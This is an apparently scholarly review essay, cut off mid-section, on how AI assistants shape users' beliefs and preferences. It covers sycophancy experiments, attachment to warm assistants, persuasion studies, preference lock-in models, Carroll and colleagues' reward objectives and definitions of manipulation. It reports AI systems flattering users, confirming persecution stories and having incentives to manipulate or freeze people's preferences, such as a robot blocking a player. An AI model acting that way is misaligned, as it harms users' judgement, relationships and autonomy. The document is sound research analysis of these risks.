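In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of sycophancy that is hard to check against facts. For example, a user might say "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant might reply that she did what was right for her. This reply contradicts what she said but still tells her what she hoped to hear.

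One study tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in all of them. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts can be wrong, but disagreement in half the cases is hard to attribute to independent judgement. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure may not hold for current models.

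Three experiments then compared people who received sycophantic advice with people who received advice that didn't take their side. In two, people imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply. In the third, people discussed a real dispute of their own with an assistant over eight turns.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
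|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or neutral in tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source significantly changed these results. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firmer views and knew the other person. Both groups talked to an assistant or read a reply, so part of the gap may come from the critical advice making people less sure of themselves.

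The first outcome is a belief, or at least a judgement that new considerations could change. The second looks more like a preference, but it could follow from the first. A woman who thinks she was right has less reason to apologise to her sister, even if she cares about her as much as ever. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This is consistent with the assistant changing what people noticed and believed. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the missing perspective afterwards and asking again about the apology.

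People also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. This is evidence that they intended to rely on the assistant more, but nobody recorded whether they did. People gave higher ratings to the answers that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make peace, so a developer who trained on those ratings would get more such answers. Williams and colleagues had to simulate this incentive, whereas these ratings came from real people.

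### Liking an assistant and wanting it

A single conversation can't reveal a habit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The more "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed feelings, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

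The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was, first session | +11 | Enjoyment |
| How engaging the assistant was, twentieth session | +4 | Enjoyment |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Usefulness |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Attachment |
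| Acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 | Reliance |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Closest to a preference |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | Belief |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Belief |

Over the month, people came to enjoy the warmer assistants less but grew sadder about losing them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want something more and more while enjoying it less.

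The intention to seek companionship is the best evidence among these experiments that assistants change preferences. Learning what such companions are like doesn't explain it, because people who find something less enjoyable than it first seemed should want it less. Merely discovering that warm assistants exist doesn't explain it either, because in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the assistant's warmth had no significant effect on this intention a month later. A better explanation for someone who thinks tastes are stable is that conversation had become like the restaurant habit, so going without it now felt worse. Changed beliefs could also have contributed, since a companion that seems conscious may seem more worth having.

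The researchers also classified each person by how their liking and wanting changed over the month. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell. Some people would fall into this group by chance whichever assistant they used, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer assistant instead of a colder one, about one more fell into the group. When the conversations were also personal rather than political, the figure was one more for every 11.

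Using a warmer assistant for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties. The results therefore show no sign of a benefit that might justify the attachment, or of serious harm to the average person. The participants came from the general public, so the results may not hold for people who are already isolated or unwell.

The fall from 11 points to 4 also matters for reward models. Developers usually collect comparisons from brief, separate interactions, where warm assistants have their greatest advantage. A reward model fitted to these comparisons could describe people's first impressions accurately and still overestimate how much they would enjoy the assistant a month later. If developers then made assistants warmer because of the reward model, they would increase the demand for companionship that it had appeared only to measure. People responded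 most strongly to a moderately warm version. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that, but models had been getting warmer since 2023.

### Persuasion on purpose

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tests AI systems that, unlike the assistants in the studies above, were instructed to win people over to a cause. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British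 fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts matched it. This suggests that the conversations mostly changed people's beliefs. Someone who learns what a charity does with £10 may give £10 without caring more about children. But a person can also give because she feels moved or pressured, so the donations alone don't show what changed. They also don't measure reliance on AI.

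Belief changes of this kind can last. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would call that an improvement, so lasting influence is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. The paper also cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated model, even though its role was to assist with the writing rather than to debate them.

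Persuasion experiments measure how well a system persuades when told to, but they don't establish that an assistant trained on approval will learn to persuade unprompted. Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant to that question. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study involving Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. These categories correspond roughly to beliefs, preferences and actions taken in reliance on the assistant.

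Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and more often when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some of these, assistants confirmed users' stories of persecution, confidently passed moral judgment on people who weren't there, or wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users rated these riskier conversations higher than others, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggested they would. Because transcripts record only what was said, the researchers could judge the potential for distortion but mostly could not find out whether a user's beliefs or values had changed, or what they would have been otherwise.

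### Models that learn from people who learned from models

The next version of an assistant may learn from what its users say now. If those users are repeating what the current version told them, developers may mistake the model's influence for independent evidence of what people think.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of this loop. People try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes her own imperfect observations, tells the assistant what she now believes, and adjusts her belief in light of its reply. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. Both the users and the assistant double-count evidence. A user treats the reply as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what she said earlier, and the assistant then counts her increased confidence as new evidence.

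Let $n$ be the number of users, $a$ the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief and $b$ the weight each user gives to the assistant's, where a weight of 1 means treating it as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group is certain not to settle on the truth if

$$n\,a\,b > 1$$

Each time around the loop, the confidence that the assistant has broadcast returns multiplied by $nab$. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, that factor is 4. The returning confidence then grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so accidents in the early evidence determine what everyone ends up believing with great confidence. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the returning confidence fades and the observations determine what everyone believes.

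Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 users the weights need to be only a little above 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the weights change as the group grows, and they acknowledge that people tend to trust each voice less in a larger crowd. If the assistant merely averages its users, so that $a = 1/n$, the condition becomes $b > 1$, and lock-in requires people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Some people might, but this is a much stronger assumption. The result also assumes that users never realise the assistant has been learning from them.

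The proof is about beliefs, which the group can get wrong because there is a true value. There may be no such value for a taste in music or a view of what makes a good life. The loop could still make people's preferences more alike, but one couldn't call that an error on the same grounds.

The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred agents discussed four contested topics with an "authority" that could see all their opinions. GPT-4.1-Nano played both the agents and the authority. In every case the opinions converged, usually near one end of the scale. This shows that language models instructed to trust an authority can behave as the theory predicts. The result may not carry over to people, who also have friends, newspapers and experiences of their own, and a hundred copies of one small model may agree too easily.

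Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They mainly measured the variety of ideas related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the site switched to a new version of a model, the trend turned downwards in all three cases they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

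The turning points are suggestive, because most other causes would not change suddenly on the date of an update. But a new version can also attract different users or prompt people to try different tasks. People's messages to a chatbot are also only indirect evidence of their beliefs, and weak evidence of their preferences. For example, a user who asks only for help with her tax return may still be religious. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments.

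### Assistants that hold people to their past values

An assistant shared by many people could make them more alike, while a personal one could make each person more like their past self. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model the second possibility. They take Kanwal and Tran's idea that alignment should concern how preferences develop and apply it to whole populations.

In their model, a person has values $V$, her assistant has an estimate $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, the changes over time are

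$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $w$ is how quickly she learns from experience, $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and $\alpha$ is how strongly it pulls her towards that estimate. Because the estimate is built from her past, the pull is always backwards. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, she ends up trailing behind them by

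$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

while the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate settles at $v/\lambda$. The table applies these formulas with $v = 0.002$ and $w = 0.05$, the model's default settings.

| Assistant's pull $\alpha$ | Assistant's learning speed $\lambda$ | Her distance from what would serve her best | Her distance from the assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
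| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

The assistant's estimate is equally accurate in the first three rows, but in the third she is six times as far from what would serve her as she would be without the assistant's pull. People in this model decide whether to use an assistant by how well it fits their present values, so she has no reason to stop. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Like the woman with the cooking videos, she can't tell from how well the system fits her values whether it is learning them or holding them in place.

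Sycophancy strengthens the trap by hiding a poor fit. In their formula, a person whose values were 0.5 away from the assistant's estimate would use it 29% of the time if she judged the mismatch correctly. If flattery made the squared mismatch seem a fifth as large, she would use it 78% of the time.

In this case, the assistant interferes with the user's preferences by preventing them from changing. Compared with how those preferences would have changed naturally, keeping them fixed is as much an influence as changing them. A survey that measured only changes in people's values would miss this influence.

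Tomašev and colleagues also consider the case where people's values help determine conditions, as when voters' views shape institutions. If people's values change more slowly, institutions do too, which leaves people with less to adapt to. They call this double stagnation. If institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the pace that outside forces such as technology would set. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the pace falls to a seventh.

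These are consequences of equations, and nobody has measured the quantities in them for real assistants. The backward pull is an assumption, and an assistant that knew a user's values well might instead help her question them. "Lock-in" is also a strong word for what the basic equations imply, because after a sudden change a person always catches up eventually as long as her assistant keeps learning. With a strong pull of 0.5 and the default learning speeds, her remaining distance would halve roughly every 90 steps, compared with every 14 without the assistant. The simulation in which strongly influenced people appeared trapped followed them for only 120 steps after the change. In practice, a long enough delay could still amount to lock-in, because a person might die before catching up.

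The most debatable assumption is that people's values ought to move toward $E$, which is whatever current conditions reward. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model can't distinguish a healthy change in norms from a harmful one. For example, if a government began to reward people for informing on their neighbours, an assistant that slowed their adjustment to the new incentive would count as a failure under the model.

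## Which preferences should count when a person changes

The model used by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero specifies which values would serve people best. Without that specification, they could not have said that people had fallen behind. Designers of real assistants have no such specification, so they have to decide whether to judge an assistant by the preferences a person had before a change, by the ones she has afterwards, or in some other way.

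Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to compare the answers. They examined eight that sound reasonable and found a problem with each.

### One reward function for each state of mind

A Markov decision process is the usual description of a task in reinforcement learning. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change the person as well as the world:

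$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The same step can therefore have several scores. A woman at a party may score a fourth drink high at midnight and low at breakfast the next morning. Her reward function at breakfast also covers what she should do at midnight, since people have views about how others should treat them when they are in a different frame of mind.

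A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob material about conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the material, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his original way of thinking. These are his scores for one step:

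| | Shown the material | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original reward function | −100 | 10 |
| By his reward function as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Bob originally wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once converted he wants always to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is ambiguous.

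Another case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man, also called Derek, wants to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to dislike the life and score each step of it −10.

### Eight objectives

An objective defines how these scores are combined. Most of the eight objectives add up the scores from all the steps, and differ in which reward function they use for each step.

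| Objective | What the system looks for | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest total, scoring each step by the reward function he has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Highest total by the function he ends up with | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | Highest total by the function he started with | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
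| Natural-shifts reward | Highest total, scoring each step by the function he would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest real-time reward among policies that don't alter how his cognitive state develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Highest score for the present step by his present function | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
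| Privileged reward | Highest total by one function that the designers consider correct | Depends on the function | Depends on the function |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every function, which no other such policy improves on | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward scores each moment using the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over many steps come closest to this objective. For Bob, exposure scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. The total is 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and 100 after three, compared with 30. A system with a horizon of at least three steps will therefore convert him, which is consistent with the theorem about long horizons.

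Real-time reward can also favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it, so it can't always be defended by saying that the person, like Bob, ends up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues construct such a case, illustrated here with partly invented numbers. Suppose a man rates being left alone 10 and being influenced 5. Influence would put him in a state of mind where he rated them 25 and 20. He prefers being left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving him alone yields a total reward of 100, while influencing him at every step but the last yields 190, because he rates both options higher in the second state.

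Another defence is that the original Bob should have given exposure a much lower score if he objected so strongly to conversion. By the same reasoning, the converted Bob should then raise his score for exposure, and the two could keep changing their scores to outweigh each other indefinitely.

Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement. Training a chatbot on users' ratings of whole conversations would be similar. But final reward ignores every earlier evaluation, so the system gains by changing the person into someone who approves of what it did. With Bob, a single step is enough, because he scores the exposure at 100 once it has converted him. Derek's assistant does best by keeping him writing until the last step and then stopping, apparently because his old ambition then returns in time for him to approve of it all.

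Initial reward, which judges a system only by what the person wanted at the start, works for Bob only if he starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he happens to change his mind, it will convert him back. Initial reward seems safer because the system ignores a person's later reward functions, but the system can still have a reason to change them. Developers do something similar if they learn what a person wants at the start and then train a system to pursue it over a long period.

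Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for a system unnaturally keeping a person at a particular reward function during their interactions. They illustrate it with a video game in which a player and a robot make soup together. The player enjoys delivering finished soups, and doing any task makes her like it more. If the robot maximises her initial reward, it has an incentive to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise their score, because she might start to enjoy it. If it maximises real-time reward, it has an incentive to make her carry onions instead. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so she can get more enjoyment from onions, and the robot gains by blocking her way to the plates until she gives up and carries onions.

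If a system has kept a person's preferences from changing, asking the person again from time to time may not undo this lock-in, since they may repeat the same preferences. Optimising for a person's initial reward function can also lead a system to change the preferences it serves. Derek's original reward function favours a life as a poet, but the assistant can give him that life only by turning him into someone who dislikes it.

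Natural-shifts reward was designed to avoid lock-in. Suppose a man using a therapy chatbot endorses some unhealthy habits of thought but would have begun to question them on his own within a year. A system that maximises initial reward would go on encouraging those habits, while one that maximises natural-shifts reward would follow his natural development. But it can't aim for anything better than that development, so it wouldn't help a man who would never have questioned his habits. It also doesn't protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him to act on it.

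Constrained real-time reward forbids the influence outright by allowing only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops exactly as it would have without the system. This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also prevent a language tutor from giving a student a taste for Spanish novels. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can do nothing under this constraint.

Myopic reward leaves out the future, but it still favours clickbait, and it makes Derek a poet because he wants to be one now. It is also hard to be sure that a system is myopic. Suppose a video site picks the video its model predicts will lead to the longest session, and regularly retrains the model on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the same policy as planning the whole session, even though the system picks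 only one video at a time.

Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right reward function. One candidate, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is what a person would want if she knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a person in that condition and ask her, so the designers must guess. Even if they choose the correct function, pursuing it may require changing the person so that she no longer has it, as with Derek.

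### Policies that every reward function accepts

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective, ParetoUD, to permit influence without having to say which influence is legitimate. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if, by every reward function the person could come to have, it is at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

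$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's total expected reward under $\theta$ over the whole period, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would do better by staying out of it. It also resembles a test Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, which steer people's choices through small changes to how options are presented. Under his test, people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial.

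If several policies pass, ParetoUD requires one that is Pareto efficient among them, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. A system may therefore encourage either career, but ParetoUD doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly between people might help with that choice.

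Such agreement is rare in their examples. The original Bob prefers to see no conspiracy material, so every policy that shows him some fails. Inaction always passes because it is as good as itself, and here it is the only policy that passes. The rule also becomes stricter as a system gets better at changing people. If the system could turn Taylor into someone who loved being stuck, that possible person would object to both careers, and the system would have to do nothing.

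The name "unambiguously desirable" is also too strong. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is rather implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He therefore drinks one, which he scores at −1. A system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under his original reward function, this scores 0, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

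ParetoUD still permits the influence. The anxious Charlie also thinks that two units are better than one, and his anxiety counts equally against both policies. He may wish that the system had never made him anxious, but his reward function can't represent this wish because it scores the system's actions and their effects on the world, not the change in his own state of mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no direct way to represent such meta-preferences. Adding them would let Charlie object, but would probably also reduce the number of policies that everyone accepts.

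### Adding the person to the state of the world

Treating a person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world might seem to avoid the problem. A single reward function could then assign a value to showing conspiracy material to a conspiracy theorist, just as it assigns a value to having an umbrella in the rain.

If this means that each step gets the score the person would give it at that step, it is the same as real-time reward. If it means something else, somebody still has to decide how to score showing Bob the material when his two reward functions disagree. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can rewrite any objective they have chosen as a single fixed reward function, as long as the state includes a record of everything that has happened so far. But this applies equally to all eight objectives, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

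Similarly, Stigler and Becker keep the utility function fixed and attribute changes in behaviour to consumption capital. A fixed function that fits behaviour is enough to predict it, but a system deciding whether to change someone needs a function that also compares how well off he is before and after. Stigler and Becker can make this comparison for the heroin user because they assume that a unit of euphoria is always worth the same to him.

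We can't get that comparison from Bob's choices. Suppose we add 200 to every score given by his original reward function. It still ranks all policies the same way, so his choices wouldn't reveal the change. But leaving him alone now earns 210 a step, while exposing him earns only 100 even at the first step, so a system that maximises real-time reward will never convert him. Adding a constant to every score in a Bradley–Terry reward model also leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Two models fitted to Bob's comparisons before and after his conversion therefore wouldn't determine the offset between their scores, on which the decision depends. Final reward has the same problem, but initial reward and ParetoUD avoid it because they compare policies by one reward function at a time.

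A defender of stable tastes might still describe Bob better. Perhaps he has always wanted to understand the world, and the material has misled him about how to do it. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they expect that designers may have to treat it as one, because beliefs and preferences are very hard to separate when learning rewards. If we could separate them, we could judge the system by what Bob would want if he had true beliefs. That standard would be a reason to leave him alone, but it would not help with Derek, who may have no false beliefs about poetry before or after he takes it up.

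The same numbers can also describe a change that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores them at 100 and −100. A rule that uses only these scores must treat Diana and Bob the same way, so it will either convert Bob or leave Diana on the sofa.

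Some people would accept that result because Diana has said she wants to be left alone. Treating the two differently requires information the model leaves out, such as whether the influence works by deception. Carroll and colleagues agree that a complete description would include everything relevant, but doubt that designers could elicit all of it in practice.

### Choosing for a future self

Philosophers have long discussed similar choices that people make for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a "present-aim theory", according to which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to initial reward. Derek is a problem for the theory because his present aim leads him into a life he will dislike. A defender can reply that the theory applies afresh at each moment, so Derek should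 stop writing once he no longer wants to be a poet. But this reply gives him no reason to avoid that life in the first place, and it gives Bob no reason to stop reading about conspiracies once he has been converted.

It might be better to judge a life as a whole, from no particular point in time. Parfit thought this was impossible in practice because people always evaluate their lives from some point in time. Carroll and colleagues' objectives can be seen as attempts to have an assistant make this timeless judgment for them.

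In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist argues that a person should consider the different people she could become and how each would evaluate the world they would live in. This takes into account the views of people who would know the life from living it. It also requires us to trust their views, even when, like the converted Bob, they approve of their lives because of what the system did to them. Bykvist's defenders could exclude people who are the product of illegitimate influence, but they would then need a separate account of legitimacy, since these people's evaluations don't provide one.

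Some experiences, such as having a child, may change what a person values in ways she can't properly imagine beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised the related doubt in 2006 that such a decision also changes the standards for judging whether it was rational.

This conclusion seems too sweeping for Taylor. Everyone Taylor might become agrees that staying stuck is worst, which gives Taylor a good reason to do something. Paul's defenders can accept this and point out that it doesn't help Taylor choose between cooking and teaching. Carroll and colleagues' model also makes the choice easier than it would be in life, because it assumes the system knows in advance how each person Taylor might become would score everything. If Paul is right about what people can imagine,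 Taylor couldn't supply those scores.

Pettigrew disagrees with Paul. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that people weight their different selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average utility. The newcomer in Bernheim and colleagues' example does something similar when she weighs her present outlook against the one she would acquire by taking up sailing.

The weights are hard to choose. If the original and converted Bob count equally, a step of exposure scores 0 on average and a step of being left alone scores −45, so the system should convert him. The original Bob needs a weight of about 65% to prevent this. The result also depends on the units. Doubling both of the original Bob's scores would not change his preferences, but equal weights would then give −50 for exposure and −40 for being left alone, so the system should not convert him.

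Carroll and colleagues raise two further objections. First, a person who reconsiders the weights at each decision may make plans and then abandon them. Second, a person's present utilities may already reflect how much she thinks her future selves should count. The original Bob gives exposure −100 even if he would be a happy conspiracy theorist, so he seems to have already considered that future self and decided against him. Applying weights to the scores would then count that decision twice.

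Pettigrew's distinction between local and global utilities offers a reply to the second objection. Local utilities represent what a person values at one time. Global utilities are weighted combinations of the local ones from different times, and she should use these for decisions, so we should ask Bob only what he values now and apply the weights afterwards. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people can separate the two so neatly, but still consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward. Paul wrote in 2022 that she was not convinced by it. The theory at least makes designers state how much each self counts, whereas a system that maximises clicks applies weights that nobody may have noticed choosing.

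### Work since 2024

Later authors have mostly taken up the problem without settling on any of the eight objectives. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) cites Carroll and colleagues on how hard it is to tell legitimate preference change from undue influence. It applies the conflict between present and future selves to AI companions, asking whether a companion should give a user what she wants now or challenge her for her long-term benefit.

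Kanwal and Tran build on the model more directly. They separate beliefs from preferences, and instead of searching for a single objective, they limit how a system may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being. They object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. This is slightly wrong, because inaction is always unambiguously desirable but need not be Pareto efficient. Under ParetoUD, Taylor's system can't do nothing, since encouraging either career is better by every reward function. But they are right that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction.

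Some of their limits would help with Bob. Under one, the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out converting Bob with false stories, but it would permit a nudge to Diana as long as the trainer didn't mislead her. Another restricts how far and how fast preferences may move from a baseline, which need not be inaction. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be the effect a human tutor would have.

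A third limit requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened when they look back at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, because the converted Bob has no complaints. The limits therefore have to work together, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how strict each should be. A strict limit on movement would keep Diana on the sofa, while a loose one would give little protection to someone whom a system had converted using only true stories.

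All these proposals assume that we can tell when a person has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order and layout changed so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was difficult.

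Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided over the sessions, perhaps by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers varied without a clear pattern, and they may have been tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, neither, or some combination, and conclude that it depends on why the answer changed.

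Any method that gives each cognitive state its own reward function needs a way to tell a change in preference from a mistake. If a woman favours the younger patient on Monday and the older one on Thursday, a system could record two reward functions, or one function and a mistake. The difference matters especially under ParetoUD, because her Thursday answer would be enough to block a policy she supports on every other day, even if it was only the result of a bad night's sleep.

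## Telling manipulation from legitimate value change

People who would let a trainer coax Diana off the sofa, but would not let a system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, probably object both to what Bob would become and to how he would change. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers have tried to define manipulation in a way that captures what is wrong with such influence.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

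Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ingredients in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises its reward in training. To establish this, a researcher needs to know the whole training process as well as the objective. For example, a language model that learned to imitate novels and online arguments may reproduce the manipulation in them even though manipulation never raised its reward. A researcher who knows both the process and the objective can look for ways the system's actions affect its reward through their effect on the person, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did. There is no agreed way to divide a person into beliefs and preferences for this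 analysis, and the system may represent the person in quite different terms. The incentive may also stay hidden or go unpursued, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, and a system with random settings could manipulate somebody by chance.

A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, and it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. They cite a definition by Ashton with four conditions. Alice's assistant would intend to raise her satisfaction by soothing her if it could have done something else, can observe her satisfaction, foresees that soothing will raise it, and benefits when it rises. Foresight is the hard condition to check, because a language model's predictions about the world are not stored in a form people can easily read.

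Kenton and colleagues suggest a behavioural test that could help, similar to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation. Developers could retrain the assistant in a setting where soothing Alice no longer raised her satisfaction, and see whether it stopped soothing her. This would separate behaviour the system learned for its effect from behaviour it picked up by imitation or accident, which may be as much as "intent" can mean here. If the definition leaves out intent, a covert, harmful and well-rewarded action would count as manipulation even if the system took it only once while trying actions at random, which seems too strict.

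Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could measure it by asking her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether an app changed her habits may prompt her to agree that it did. They could instead test how well she can predict what the system will do, but they would still have to decide what she needs to know for its influence not to count as covert. She might not know that an algorithm is choosing her videos, or she might know this but not what its developers trained it to maximise.

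Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This leaves out a common case. A woman may notice that a countdown clock on a shopping site is hurrying her, resent it and buy the coat anyway. She hasn't accepted the influence, but she hasn't been coerced either, since she could have closed the page.

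Measuring harm, like measuring influence, requires a baseline. For a recommender, the baseline could be random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's service or no platform at all, and the choice may change the conclusion. Even with a baseline, people will disagree about which differences are harmful, especially in politics. Some researchers avoid this dispute by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include a system that orders maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding, even though such a system has to influence the pupil to be useful.

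### Bypassing reason or hiding the influence

Philosophers disagree about which of these ingredients is central. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes three main approaches, following the philosopher Robert Noggle. One treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate, as subliminal messages do. Another treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as in some cases of blackmail. The third treats it as trickery, as when Iago stokes Othello's jealousy.

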